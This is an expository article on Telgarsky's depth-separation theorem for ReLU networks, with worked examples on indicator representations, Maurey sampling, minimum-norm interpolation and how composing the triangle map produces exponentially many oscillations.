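# Telgarsky's depth separation for neural networks and the indicator representation of one-dimensional functions

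## Layers, width and the question of what depth adds

A neural network computes a function by passing its input through successive layers of simple units. A depth separation is a theorem that some functions need few units in a network with many layers but very many units in a network with few layers. In *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015), the computer scientist Matus Telgarsky proved one of the first depth separations for the kind of network in everyday use, and he strengthened it in *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016). The functions in his proof take a single number between 0 and 1 as input, and the proof works by counting how often a function's graph crosses a horizontal line.

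Telgarsky's *Deep learning theory lecture notes* (2021) also contain a short formula that writes a differentiable function on [0,1] as a network with one hidden layer and infinitely many units. The total size of the weights in that network is one measure of how hard the function is for a shallow network to represent, and small deep networks can compute functions for which this total is very large.

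### A network small enough to work by hand

Each node in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. Telgarsky uses a common choice of function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Training adjusts the weights and constants. In a feedforward network, values move only from input to output, and the rows of nodes in between are called hidden layers.

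An example network has one input x. Its first hidden layer has two nodes, u = max(0, x) and v = max(0, 2x − 4). Its second hidden layer has one node, w = max(0, u − v − 1), and its output is y = 2w.

| x | u | v | u − v − 1 | w | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

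The width of a network is the largest number of nodes in any layer, here 2. Its size is the total number of nodes, here 3, since the plain doubling at the end does not count as a node.

Depth is harder to state because authors count it differently. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, count only hidden layers and would call the example a 2-layer network. Many other papers also count the output layer, so "depth k" means k − 1 hidden layers and the example has depth 3. Telgarsky counts rows of nodes above the input. His constructions end in a ReLU node rather than a bare weighted sum, so he would include the doubling in w, as max(0, 2u − 2v − 2), and count two layers.

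The same theorem can therefore be described in two ways. Telgarsky describes Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir's result for high-dimensional inputs as separating 3-layer from 2-layer networks, while Mukherjee and Talukdar describe it as separating 2-layer from 1-layer networks. Miscounting by one layer does no harm when a theorem compares k layers with k³, but it changes the claim when the depths differ by only one.

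The graph of y is flat up to x = 1, rises with slope 2 to x = 2, falls with slope −2 to x = 3 and is flat after that, so it has four straight pieces, called affine pieces. Every ReLU network with one input has a graph made of finitely many such pieces. The input x is a straight line. A weighted sum of functions with straight pieces also has straight pieces, and it can bend only where one of those functions bends. Applying max(0, z) leaves the graph unchanged where it is above zero and flattens it where it is below, which can add a bend only where the graph crosses zero. Because the network has finitely many nodes, its graph has finitely many bends.

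The bend of y at x = 2 comes from the node v. The other two bends, at 1 and 3, come from the node w, because the sum u − v − 1 crosses zero once as it rises and again as it falls. (The bend of u at 0 disappears because w is 0 on both sides of it.) The input to a node in the first hidden layer is a straight line, which crosses zero at most once, so the node's output bends at most once. One hidden layer with m nodes therefore yields at most m + 1 pieces. A node in a later layer can bend every time its incoming sum crosses zero.

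At this scale the second layer saves nothing. Three nodes in a single hidden layer give the same function:

y = 2 max(0, x − 1) − 4 max(0, x − 2) + 2 max(0, x − 3).

### One hidden layer is already enough

The same rewriting works for any bent line on a bounded interval. Each bend needs one node, whose weight is the change of slope there. A constant sets the starting height, and one more node sets the starting slope. Joining enough points on the graph of a continuous function on such an interval gives a bent line close to the function, so one hidden layer of ReLU nodes can approximate the function as closely as one likes.

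The conclusion also holds for several inputs, though the proof is harder. In 1989, George Cybenko, Ken-ichi Funahashi, and the team of Hornik, Stinchcombe and White all published versions of this universal approximation theorem for nodes with an S-shaped response. One hidden layer is enough to approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set. In 1993, Leshno and colleagues showed that the continuous functions that can replace the S-shaped one are exactly those that are not polynomials, which include the ReLU.

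The universal approximation theorems leave open what depth adds because they put no useful limit on width. Cybenko's proof assumes that some continuous function cannot be approximated and derives a contradiction, so it gives neither a network nor a count of its nodes. Constructions that do give a count can require very many nodes. One in Telgarsky's notes uses two hidden layers, divides the d-dimensional unit cube into cells of side δ and builds a small bump for each cell, which requires at least (1/δ)^d nodes. With ten inputs and δ = 1/10, that is at least ten billion nodes.

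Some functions need far fewer nodes. In 1993 Andrew Barron used a condition on Fourier transforms to identify a class of functions for which the error of a one-hidden-layer network with m nodes falls like 1/√m, whatever the number of inputs. A shallow network is a good choice for a function in this class if the constant in front of the 1/√m is modest.

The case for depth therefore has to rest on particular functions that a small deep network computes but only a very large shallow network can approximate. Funahashi had already proposed studying whether networks with more layers could realize a given mapping with fewer units or connections, as Berzal recalls in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026).

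### Two ways to measure a miss

We need a measure of error to say how well one function approximates another. The uniform error between two functions f and g on [0,1] is the largest gap |f(x) − g(x)|. The L1 error is the average gap, the integral of |f(x) − g(x)| from 0 to 1. Since an average cannot exceed a maximum, a small uniform error guarantees a small L1 error. But the L1 error can be small even when the uniform error is large. For example, if g is zero everywhere and f is zero except for a triangular spike of height 1 on a base of width 0.002, the uniform error is 1 and the L1 error is 0.001.

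An approximation result is most convincing when it bounds the uniform error, because the bound then holds at every point. An impossibility result is most convincing when it shows that the L1 error is large, because a large uniform error might mean only that each shallow network misses a single spike and matches the target everywhere else.

The problem with uniform error is clearer when the target is a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2. ReLU networks compute continuous functions, so they all have uniform error at least 1/2 against the step, regardless of depth or size. Yet two ReLU nodes can form a steep ramp with arbitrarily small L1 error. Telgarsky prefers L1 for lower bounds because the aim is to show failure over a large region rather than at a few points. L1 lower bounds are also stronger, since an L1 error of at least 1/32 implies a uniform error of at least 1/32.

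### Earlier results on depth

The oldest comparisons concern Boolean circuits, whose gates compute AND, OR and NOT on bits. The test case was parity, which is whether the number of 1s among n bits is odd. In *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds for Small Depth Circuits* (1986), Håstad proved that a parity circuit of fixed depth k needs a number of gates exponential in n^(1/(k−1)), which is close to the best possible bound. He also proved that for every k, certain functions have circuits of depth k and linear size but need exponential size at depth k − 1. Such a separation between every pair of neighbouring depths is called a depth hierarchy. These results do not obviously carry over to networks that compute with real numbers.

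Delalleau and Bengio raised that point in 2011 in *Shallow vs. Deep Sum-Product Networks* and addressed it for one kind of real-valued network. Each node computes either a product or a weighted sum with positive weights, so the whole network computes a polynomial. One family of these polynomials starts from x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and repeatedly replaces each variable with a copy of that expression in new variables. With n inputs, the deep network has n − 1 nodes. Multiplied out, the polynomial contains 2^(√n − 1) different products, and a network with one hidden layer needs a node for each. For n = 1,024, the deep network has 1,023 nodes and the shallow one needs more than two billion. The bound covers only exact representation, so it does not rule out a small shallow network that closely approximates the polynomial. It also does not apply to networks of ReLU nodes.

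The first results for ReLU networks came from counting linear regions, the equivalent of affine pieces for functions of several inputs. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks*, showed that deep networks can have many more regions than shallow ones with the same number of nodes, in the limit of many layers. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, improved the bound so that it shows this advantage at moderate depth too. With one input, their formula guarantees that some network with ten hidden layers of two nodes each has at least 1,536 pieces, while a single hidden layer of twenty nodes gives at most 21. Montúfar and colleagues explain the growth as folding. A layer can send several separate regions of the input to the same values, and whatever later layers compute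 from those values appears in each region.

Counting pieces still does not bound the error. A zigzag with a million pieces and a height of 0.001 lies within 0.001 of a flat line, so a network that outputs a constant approximates it very well.

The technique of iterating a zigzag predates all of this work on ReLU networks. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, studied recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back in as inputs, and needed to read off the digits of a number one at a time. Multiplying by 9 and dropping the whole part shifts a base-9 expansion by one place, but that map has jumps, and their nodes compute only continuous functions. So they replaced it with a continuous zigzag of nine straight pieces, which agrees with the shift on the numbers they used, whose base-9 digits are all even. Each further pass brings up the next digit and multiplies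 the number of pieces by nine. They studied what such networks can compute at all and did not compare them with shallower ones.

### What Telgarsky proved

Telgarsky proved a lower bound on the error of approximating one standard network with another. The target is a ReLU network, and the bound applies to every ReLU network that is much shallower and not exponentially large. The 2015 note measured error as the share of misclassified points in a finite set, and the 2016 paper used L1 error. Telgarsky acknowledged that his result, like Håstad's, covers only a countable family of specially built functions, which is in no sense dense among functions in general. His theorem also needs a much larger difference in depth than Håstad's, which separates circuits that differ by a single layer.

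Informally, the 2016 theorem is that for every whole number k, there is a ReLU network with about 2k³ layers and a constant number of nodes per layer that no ReLU network with at most k layers and at most 2^k nodes can approximate with L1 error below 1/64.

The version in the lecture notes is tighter. For every L of at least 2, the deep network has 2L² + 4 layers and 3L² + 6 nodes, and any ReLU network with at most L layers and at most 2^L nodes has L1 error at least 1/32. For L = 30, the deep network has 1,804 layers and 2,706 nodes, while a network of 30 layers or fewer needs more than a billion nodes to get an average error below 1/32. For comparison, the target swings between 0 and 1, and always guessing 1/2 gives an average error of 1/4.

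## Writing a one-dimensional function as a sum of indicators

The threshold indicator 1[x ≥ b] equals 1 when x is at least b and 0 otherwise. A hidden layer of nodes that compute such indicators produces a staircase function. Each node adds a step at its threshold b, with height equal to the node's outgoing weight. Staircases are cruder than the piecewise linear functions that ReLU networks compute, but they make it easy to see how many nodes and how much total weight a network with one hidden layer needs for a given function.

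### Steps on a grid

Suppose that moving the input by some distance changes g by at most ρ times that distance. The smallest such ρ is the Lipschitz constant of g, which for a differentiable function is its steepest slope. Then ⌈ρ/ε⌉ threshold nodes (ρ/ε rounded up) approximate g to within ε everywhere on [0,1]. Telgarsky calls this result folklore, and Mukherjee and Talukdar prove it in a few lines.

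Let m = ⌈ρ/ε⌉ and place thresholds at bⱼ = j/m for j = 0, 1, …, m − 1. Give the first node the weight g(0) and every later node the increment g(bⱼ) − g(bⱼ₋₁). At an input x, the nodes with thresholds up to x are on. If bₖ is the last of these, the weights add up to

g(0) + (g(b₁) − g(0)) + … + (g(bₖ) − g(bₖ₋₁)) = g(bₖ),

because everything else cancels. So the staircase is exactly right at every threshold. Since x lies at most 1/m beyond bₖ, the error at x is at most ρ/m, which is at most ε.

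For g(x) = x², the steepest slope is 2, so the construction uses four nodes to keep the error within 1/2. Their thresholds are 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and their weights are 0, 1/16, 3/16 and 5/16. At x = 0.6, the first three nodes are on, so the output is 1/4, and the true value is 0.36. The largest error is 7/16, at x = 1, where the output is 9/16 and the true value is 1.

The grid wastes nodes on functions that are steep in one place and flat elsewhere. For example, a ramp that stays at 0 until x = 0.9 and then climbs to 1 at x = 1 has a steepest slope of 10, so an error of 0.1 takes 100 nodes, 91 of which have weight 0. Telgarsky remarks that a more careful proof would place thresholds only where they are needed. One way is to add a threshold only when g has moved by ε since the last one. Each new threshold then accounts for at least ε of the total variation of g, which is the total amount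 g rises and falls. A function with total variation V therefore needs at most V/ε nodes after the first. The ramp has total variation 1, so it needs ten nodes.

### The integral formula

On a fine grid, the increment g(bⱼ) − g(bⱼ₋₁) is close to the slope g′(bⱼ) times the spacing. As the spacing shrinks to zero, the sum over thresholds turns into an integral:

g(x) = g(0) + ∫₀¹ 1[x ≥ b] g′(b) db.

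The formula follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, without a limit argument. The theorem gives g(x) = g(0) + ∫₀ˣ g′(b) db. The indicator equals 1 for b ≤ x and 0 for b > x, so multiplying the integrand by it lets us extend the upper limit to 1 without changing the integral. The formula holds whenever g has a continuous derivative, and it still holds if g has a finite number of corners.

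The right-hand side is a network with one hidden layer of infinite width. It has a threshold node for every b in [0,1], and the node at b has outgoing weight g′(b) db. Unlike the staircase, this network equals g exactly.

Telgarsky calls the total absolute weight of such a network its mass. Here the mass is ∫|g′(b)| db, the total variation of g. For x², the derivative 2b is never negative, so the mass is the total rise, 1. The mass is also 1 for any other nondecreasing function that goes from 0 to 1, however steep it is.

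Rearranging the thresholds cannot lower the mass. A single indicator has total variation 1, and the variation of a sum is at most the sum of the variations, so the absolute weights in any threshold network that equals g must add up to at least the total variation of g. The mass is therefore a property of the function and a fair measure of the total weight needed to represent it exactly, but converting that weight into a number of nodes takes a further step.

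### Sampling a finite network

That step is a lemma that Gilles Pisier published in 1980 and attributed to Maurey. Lee Jones and Andrew Barron applied it to neural networks in the early 1990s. The idea is to treat the infinite network as an average and estimate that average from a random sample.

Write M for the mass of g, and draw a threshold b at random from [0,1] with probability density |g′(b)|/M. Let s be +1 if g is rising at b and −1 if it is falling. The random function h(x) = M·s·1[x ≥ b] is a single threshold node of weight ±M. Its average over all draws is

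∫₀¹ M·s·1[x ≥ b]·(|g′(b)|/M) db = ∫₀¹ 1[x ≥ b] g′(b) db = g(x) − g(0).

So a random node equals the function on average, though any single node approximates it poorly. We draw m nodes h₁, …, hₘ independently and use their mean as the approximation.

The lemma measures the error by the squared L2 error, which is the average over inputs of the squared gap. Write G for g − g(0). The gap between G and the mean of the sample is the sum of the m differences G − hᵢ, divided by m. Squaring the sum gives m squared terms and many cross terms, each a product of two different differences. The draws are independent and each difference averages to zero, so the cross terms average to zero as well. What remains is

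expected squared error = (1/m²) · m · E‖h − G‖² = (E‖h‖² − ‖G‖²)/m ≤ M²/m,

where E is the average over draws and ‖·‖² is the average of the square over inputs. The last step holds because h takes only the values 0 and ±M. Finally, if the average over all draws is at most M²/m, then at least one draw does that well, so a network of m thresholds with squared L2 error at most M²/m exists. Its L1 error is at most M/√m, because an average gap never exceeds the square root of the average squared gap.

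For x² with m = 100 nodes, the bound on the L2 error is 0.1. The exact expected squared error is 2/(15m), which gives a typical error of about 0.037. Ji, Telgarsky and Xian (2019) state a high-probability version of the lemma in *Neural tangent kernels, transportation mappings, and universal approximation*, which implies that a random draw is within about 4M/√m of the target 99% of the time.

Flat stretches require no indicators, because the density |g′|/M is zero there and no sampled threshold lands on them. For the ramp, every threshold falls between 0.9 and 1. Telgarsky considers this a major contrast with polynomial approximation.

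In one dimension, though, sampling uses M²/ε² nodes, while placing a step each time g changes by ε uses only about M/ε. The advantage of the sampling argument is that it doesn't require x to be a single number.

### The same formula with ReLUs

A second integration replaces the thresholds with ReLUs. Apply the formula to g′ in place of g:

g′(t) = g′(0) + ∫₀¹ 1[t ≥ b] g″(b) db.

Then integrate over t from 0 to x. The constant g′(0) becomes g′(0)x. The indicator 1[t ≥ b] contributes the length of the stretch between b and x, or nothing if x comes before b, and that is max(0, x − b). The result is

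g(x) = g(0) + g′(0)x + ∫₀¹ max(0, x − b) g″(b) db.

For x², every ReLU has the same weight density, 2, and the total weight is 2. For a bent line, g″ is zero except at the bends, so the integral reduces to the finite sum already described, with one ReLU per bend. With ReLUs, the total weight is ∫|g″|, the total change of slope, while with thresholds it is the total height gained and lost.

ReLUs can also stand in for thresholds. Write r(z) for max(0, z) and take an interval [p, q] and a small number γ. The four-node network

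[r(x − p + γ) − r(x − p) − r(x − q) + r(x − q − γ)]/γ

is 0 up to p − γ, climbs to 1 at p, stays at 1 until q and is back at 0 from q + γ onwards. It differs from the indicator of [p, q] only on the two ramps, so the L1 error is γ. The total weight is 4/γ, which means that a smaller error needs larger weights. An interval indicator accurate to 0.01 already takes four weights of ±100.

### The cheapest network through given points

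The ReLU mass describes which functions a common form of training favors. Practitioners often train with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. The size of the weights may limit a trained network more than the number of its nodes does. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, worked out the smallest penalty at which a network with one hidden layer of unlimited width can represent a function f on the whole line. They left the biases, the constants inside the nodes, out of the penalty.

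The argument starts with a single node a·max(0, wx + c). Multiplying w and c by a positive number and dividing a by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Among these rescalings, the penalty ½(a² + w²) is smallest when |a| = |w|, where it equals |a||w|. This product is also the size of the change in slope that the node produces. Penalizing squared weights therefore amounts to penalizing the total change in slope.

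The second derivative of f fixes the net weight at each bend. The only freedom left is whether a node faces right, as in max(0, x − b), or left, as in max(0, b − x), and switching between them changes f only by a straight line. Minimizing over that choice gives the cost

max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ),

where f′(±∞) are the slopes at the far ends. The second term matters for functions that hardly bend. The line f(x) = x has no bends, yet it costs 2, because the network has to build it as max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

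Savarese and colleagues then asked which function through a given set of points has the lowest cost. One answer is always to join neighbouring points with straight segments and choose suitable slopes at the two ends. For the points (−2, 1), (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (2, −1), the segments have slopes −2, 1 and −2. The slope changes by 3 twice, so the cost is 6. There are usually other answers, because a gradual change in slope adds no more to the cost than an abrupt change of the same size. When Savarese and colleagues fitted ten points with networks of 20 and 100 hidden nodes, both networks reached the minimum cost of 4.35, but their curves were visibly different.

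Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, removed this ambiguity by including the biases in the penalty. A node with weight w and bias c bends at x = −c/w, and the length √(w² + c²) equals |w|√(1 + x²). A bend at x therefore adds √(1 + x²) times its change of slope to the penalty. With this weighting and a straight-line term left out of the penalty, exactly one function through the points has the smallest penalty. Under some conditions on the data, no other function through the points has fewer bends.

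In classification, the network's output need only be at least 1 at points labelled +1 and at most −1 at points labelled −1. *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (Drabik, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes all the minimum-norm solutions for data in which the label switches at least three times, under a mild condition on where the switches lie. There are generally infinitely many such solutions if biases are not penalized. Penalizing biases makes the solution unique, with r − 1 bends for r label switches, which is the fewest possible.

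Drabik and colleagues also found that a free straight-line term matters for training, even though it does not change which functions minimize the objective. With this term, every point that satisfies the usual first-order conditions for a minimum is a global minimum. Without it, the objective for the four points above has plateaus at 7 and 11, while its minimum is 6.

Ongie, Willett and colleagues (2019) extended the analysis to several inputs in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*. With several inputs, even simple functions can require infinite weight in a network with one hidden layer. An example is the pyramid max(0, 1 − |x₁| − … − |x_d|) in two or more dimensions. Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) point out in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* that a second hidden layer makes the weight required for such pyramids finite. This difference in weight does not by itself determine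 how many nodes an approximation needs at each depth.

### Barron's theorem for many inputs

The bumps in Telgarsky's construction with two hidden layers are boxes built from intervals. For each box, the network adds d of the four-ReLU indicators, one per input, subtracts d − 1 and applies another ReLU. The result is 1 inside the box and 0 outside a slightly larger one. However, the number of boxes grows exponentially with d.

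Barron's 1993 theorem avoids boxes. It uses indicators 1[w·x ≥ b], where w·x is a weighted sum of the inputs, so that each node divides the space in two along a flat boundary. The starting point is the Fourier transform, which writes a function as a superposition of waves:

f(x) = ∫ |f̂(w)| cos(2πw·x + 2πθ(w)) dw.

Here |f̂(w)| is the strength of the wave with frequency w and θ(w) sets its phase. This is already a network with one hidden layer of infinite width, though its nodes compute cosines.

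Each cosine depends on x only through the single number z = w·x, so the one-dimensional formula applies to it. For inputs of length at most 1, z lies between −‖w‖ and ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Over that range of length 2‖w‖ the slope of the cosine is at most 2π, so thresholds can replace it with a mass of at most 4π‖w‖. Adding this up over all frequencies bounds the total mass by 2C, where

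C = 2π ∫ ‖w‖ |f̂(w)| dw

is the Barron norm of f. Maurey's lemma then supplies m thresholds with squared L2 error at most 4C²/m, for any distribution of inputs within the unit ball.

The number of inputs, d, affects this bound only through C. For the bell curve exp(−π‖x‖²), C is at most √(2πd). With ten inputs, an error of 0.1 takes about 25,000 thresholds, whereas dividing the ten-dimensional cube into boxes of side 1/10 took ten billion boxes. For some other functions, C grows exponentially with d, which makes the bound useless.

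Sampling comes closer to the best possible error rate in many dimensions than in one. Mukherjee and Talukdar report that Yuly Makovoz improved the error in d dimensions from m^(−1/2) to m^(−1/2 − 1/(2d)) in 1996, with matching lower bounds. The improved rate is 1/m for d = 1, the same as the simple staircase, but only m^(−0.55) for d = 10. With n ReLU nodes, the corresponding rate is n^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)) under a weighted version of the minimum norm. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces* (2026) extends that result from the ReLU to its integer powers.

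A large Barron norm does not show that a function is hard. Savarese and colleagues note that it gives only an upper bound on the necessary output weight, and the bound can be loose. The norm also depends on the values of f over all of space, while the theorem applies only to a ball, so two functions that agree on the ball can have very different Barron norms. The norm does not account for the weights inside the hidden layer, which must grow without limit for smooth nodes to approximate thresholds.

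### Networks close to their random starting point

Threshold representations are also used in the theory of training. Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts from random weights and adjusts them all in small steps. If the network is wide enough and suitably scaled, gradient descent can fit the data while hardly moving any single weight. Few ReLUs then switch between on and off, and the output changes almost linearly with the weights. The slope of max(0, z) is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z, so the linear approximation contains a threshold indicator for every node.

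Ji and colleagues asked which functions a network can approximate under this restriction. They start from a threshold representation f(x) = ∫ p(w) 1[w·x ≥ 0] dw, with the bias folded into w. Multiplying and dividing by G(w), the probability density of the initial weights, makes f(x) the average of (p(w)/G(w))·1[w·x ≥ 0] over random initial weights. The ratio p(w)/G(w) determines how to move each initial weight vector w. Sampling m nodes gives a finite network that approximates this average.

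The moves are small because of a random sign. Each node's output weight is proportional to a sign s = ±1, and its prescribed move is also multiplied by s. The initial weights' contribution to the output therefore has a factor of s and cancels on average, while the moves' contribution has a factor of s² = 1, so the moves reinforce one another. As the width m grows, each node has to contribute less, and the necessary move shrinks like 1/√m.

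For a continuous function of d inputs that changes only slightly over distances up to δ, a width of roughly 1/δ^(10d) is enough. Nearly the same proof gives 1/δ^(2d) for a shallow ReLU network whose weights are free to move. With one input and δ = 0.1, and ignoring other factors, the widths are ten billion nodes and a hundred nodes. Both are upper bounds, so Ji and colleagues left open whether the widths needed really differ.

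### A parabola and a wave

The table below compares x² with a function of the kind that appears in the depth separation. Let Δ be the triangle map on [0,1], which rises from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0. Applying it ten times gives Δ^10, a wave of 512 identical triangles whose slope is 1,024 or −1,024 except at the corners. The table gives the number of nodes in one hidden layer for an error of 0.1. This is uniform error for the grid and L2 error for sampling.

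| | x² | Δ^10 |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest slope | 2 | 1,024 |
| Mass, ∫\|g′\| | 1 | 1,024 |
| Thresholds, by the grid bound | 20 | 10,240 |
| Thresholds, by the sampling bound | 100 | 104,857,600 |
| ReLUs that suffice | 2 (uniform error 1/16) | 1,024 (exact) |

The wave has no flat stretches, so placing the steps more carefully doesn't reduce the number needed. The sampling bound guarantees a smaller L2 error than the constant 1/2, whose error is about 0.29, only when the network has more than 12 million nodes. ReLUs need far fewer nodes, one for each of the wave's 1,024 straight pieces. But their total weight is about 2.1 million, because the slope changes by 2,048 at each of 1,023 corners.

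The integral formula is connected to depth because each further application of Δ doubles the mass but adds only a few nodes to a deep network. The node counts in the table are all upper bounds on the number needed, so they do not prove that a smaller shallow network must fail.

Mass alone also cannot establish that Δ^10 is hard to approximate. The earlier low zigzag with a million pieces has mass 1,000, almost the same as the wave's, yet a constant approximates it very well. Δ^10 is hard to approximate because its swings are both numerous and tall. Telgarsky's 2015 and 2016 proofs capture both properties by counting how often a graph can cross the level 1/2. They do not use the integral formula.

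## How composing a triangle map produces exponentially many oscillations

A single hidden layer needs 1,024 ReLUs to compute the wave Δ^10, but a deep network made of ten copies of a three-node network, placed end to end, can compute it with 30 nodes.

### A triangle from three nodes

With r(z) standing for max(0, z), as before, the triangle map is

Δ(x) = r(2r(x) − 4r(x − 1/2)).

Two nodes compute r(x) and r(x − 1/2), and a third computes r(2r(x) − 4r(x − 1/2)). Between x = 0 and x = 1/2, only the first node is on, so the output rises from 0 to 1 with slope 2. Beyond x = 1/2 the second node is on as well, and its weight of −4 changes the slope to −2, so the output falls back to 0 at x = 1. For larger x the weighted sum is negative, and the outer ReLU replaces it with 0. Negative inputs also give 0, because neither of the first two nodes is on.

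By Telgarsky's count, k copies of this network have 3k nodes in 2k layers. For inputs between 0 and 1, the outer ReLU changes nothing, so one could drop it and pass each weighted sum to the next pair of nodes, leaving 2k nodes in k hidden layers. Telgarsky mentions in the notes that such compression is possible but keeps the simpler version.

The output of Δ always lies between 0 and 1, so it is a valid input for another copy of Δ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, gives this as the reason repeated composition suits a deep network.

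### Folding and copying

Let g be any function on [0,1] with values in [0,1]. Composing it with Δ changes its graph in one of two ways, depending on the order.

Applying Δ after g gives Δ(g(x)), which equals 2g(x) where g(x) ≤ 1/2 and 2(1 − g(x)) where g(x) > 1/2. This folds the part of the graph above height 1/2 down across that height, then stretches the whole graph vertically by a factor of 2. A line that climbs from 0 to 1 becomes a complete triangle, because its lower half now climbs to 1 and its upper half falls back to 0.

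Applying Δ before g gives g(Δ(x)), which is g(2x) on the left half of the interval and g(2 − 2x) on the right half. The new graph is a copy of g at half the width, followed by its mirror image. This is why Telgarsky originally called Δ the mirror map.

For g(x) = x², folding produces a single lopsided peak at x ≈ 0.71, where x² equals 1/2. Copying produces 4x² on the left half and 4(1 − x)² on the right.

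If g is itself Δ^k, both orders give Δ^(k+1), so both descriptions apply. The table shows the first three waves.

| x | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 3/4 | 7/8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ(x) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Δ²(x) | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Δ³(x) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The number of peaks doubles each time, from one to two to four. The doubling does not require the graph to be made of straight lines. In the 2016 paper, Telgarsky considers continuous functions whose graph repeatedly climbs from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. If f has s such peaks and g has t, then f(g(x)) has 2st, so three peaks composed with four give 24. This is because g runs through all the values between 0 and 1 once on each climb and once on each descent, or 2t times. Each run traverses the whole graph of f, forwards on a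 climb and backwards on a descent, and so produces s peaks.

### A formula for the whole wave

Write ⟨t⟩ for the fractional part of t, so that ⟨2.75⟩ = 0.75 and ⟨3⟩ = 0. Telgarsky's notes give a formula for Δ^k at every x in [0,1]:

Δ^k(x) = Δ(⟨2^(k−1)x⟩).

The proof is by induction on k. For k = 1 the formula is Δ(x) = Δ(⟨x⟩). This holds for x below 1 because ⟨x⟩ = x, and at x = 1 both sides are 0.

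Now suppose the formula holds for some k, and write Δ^(k+1)(x) as Δ^k(Δ(x)). If x is at most 1/2, then Δ(x) = 2x, and the formula for k gives

Δ^k(2x) = Δ(⟨2^(k−1) · 2x⟩) = Δ(⟨2^k x⟩),

which is the formula for k + 1. If x is greater than 1/2, then Δ(x) = 2 − 2x, and the formula for k gives

Δ^k(2 − 2x) = Δ(⟨2^k − 2^k x⟩) = Δ(⟨−2^k x⟩).

The last step drops 2^k because removing a whole number does not change the fractional part. Changing the sign of t turns its fractional part into 1 − ⟨t⟩, or leaves it at 0 if t is whole. Since Δ(z) = Δ(1 − z), the result is again Δ(⟨2^k x⟩), which completes the proof.

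With the formula, we can compute any value of the wave without iterating Δ. To find Δ^10(0.3), we multiply 0.3 by 2^9 to get 153.6, keep the fractional part 0.6, and apply Δ once to get 0.8.

The formula also describes the whole graph. As x goes from 0 to 1, the number 2^(k−1)x passes through 2^(k−1) unit intervals, and Δ^k traces one complete triangle in each. The graph therefore has 2^(k−1) identical triangles and 2^k affine pieces. Each piece has width 2^(−k) and slope 2^k or −2^k, so the mass of Δ^k in the indicator formula is 2^k. With k = 30, a network of 90 nodes has more than a billion pieces. (*From Approximation to Emergence* gives Δ^k 2^k "teeth", but that is the number of pieces. Δ itself has two pieces and one tooth.)

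### Shifting binary digits

*Geometrical theory of dynamical systems* shows that Δ discards the first binary digit of its input and, if that digit is 1, swaps 0s and 1s in the rest. Let x = 0.b₁b₂b₃… in binary. If b₁ is 0, then x is at most 1/2 and Δ(x) = 2x = 0.b₂b₃…, because doubling moves the digits one place to the left. If b₁ is 1, then Δ(x) = 2 − 2x = 1 − 0.b₂b₃…, and subtracting from 1 flips every digit.

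For example, 0.7 is 0.10110011… in binary. Its first digit is 1, so Δ shifts and flips the digits to give 0.10011001…, which is 0.6. The first digit is 1 again, and another shift and flip gives 0.11001100…, which is 0.8. The two flips cancel, so these are the digits of 0.7 from the third place on.

The formula for Δ^k applies Δ once to ⟨2^(k−1)x⟩, which is x with its first k − 1 digits removed and the rest not flipped. So Δ^k(x) has the digits of x from place k + 1 on, and they are flipped if the k-th digit of x is 1. If that digit is 0, any flips cancel. Δ^k(x) is therefore above 1/2 when digits k and k + 1 of x differ and below 1/2 when they agree, except where Δ^k(x) is exactly 1/2.

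A ReLU network could not compute the shift without the flip, because ReLU networks compute continuous functions and the plain shift jumps at 1/2. The number 1/2 has two binary expansions, 0.1000… and 0.0111…, which the plain shift sends to 0 and 1. With the flip, both expansions go to 1, so the jump disappears.

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, met the same obstacle when they stored the tape of a Turing machine, a string of 0s and 1s, in a single number. Like Siegelmann and Sontag, they used only some of the available digits, in their case 1 and 3 in base 4. This leaves a gap between the numbers that start with 1 and those that start with 3, so a continuous function can read the first digit. But the permitted numbers have total length zero, and every continuous map from an interval into them is constant, so a ReLU network cannot convert ordinary inputs into this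 form. The triangle map works at every point of [0,1], but the digits it produces may be flipped.

### Repeating other signals

Flipped digits don't change the output if the next function in the network, g, is symmetric, meaning that g(z) = g(1 − z) for every z in [0,1]. The value Δ^k(x) is either ⟨2^k x⟩ or 1 − ⟨2^k x⟩, and g is the same at both, so g(Δ^k(x)) = g(⟨2^k x⟩). The graph of g(Δ^k(x)) therefore consists of 2^k copies of g side by side, each 2^(−k) wide. Telgarsky proves this as a proposition in the 2016 paper and offers it as a simple example of the kind of structure that might characterize functions that are hard for shallow networks.

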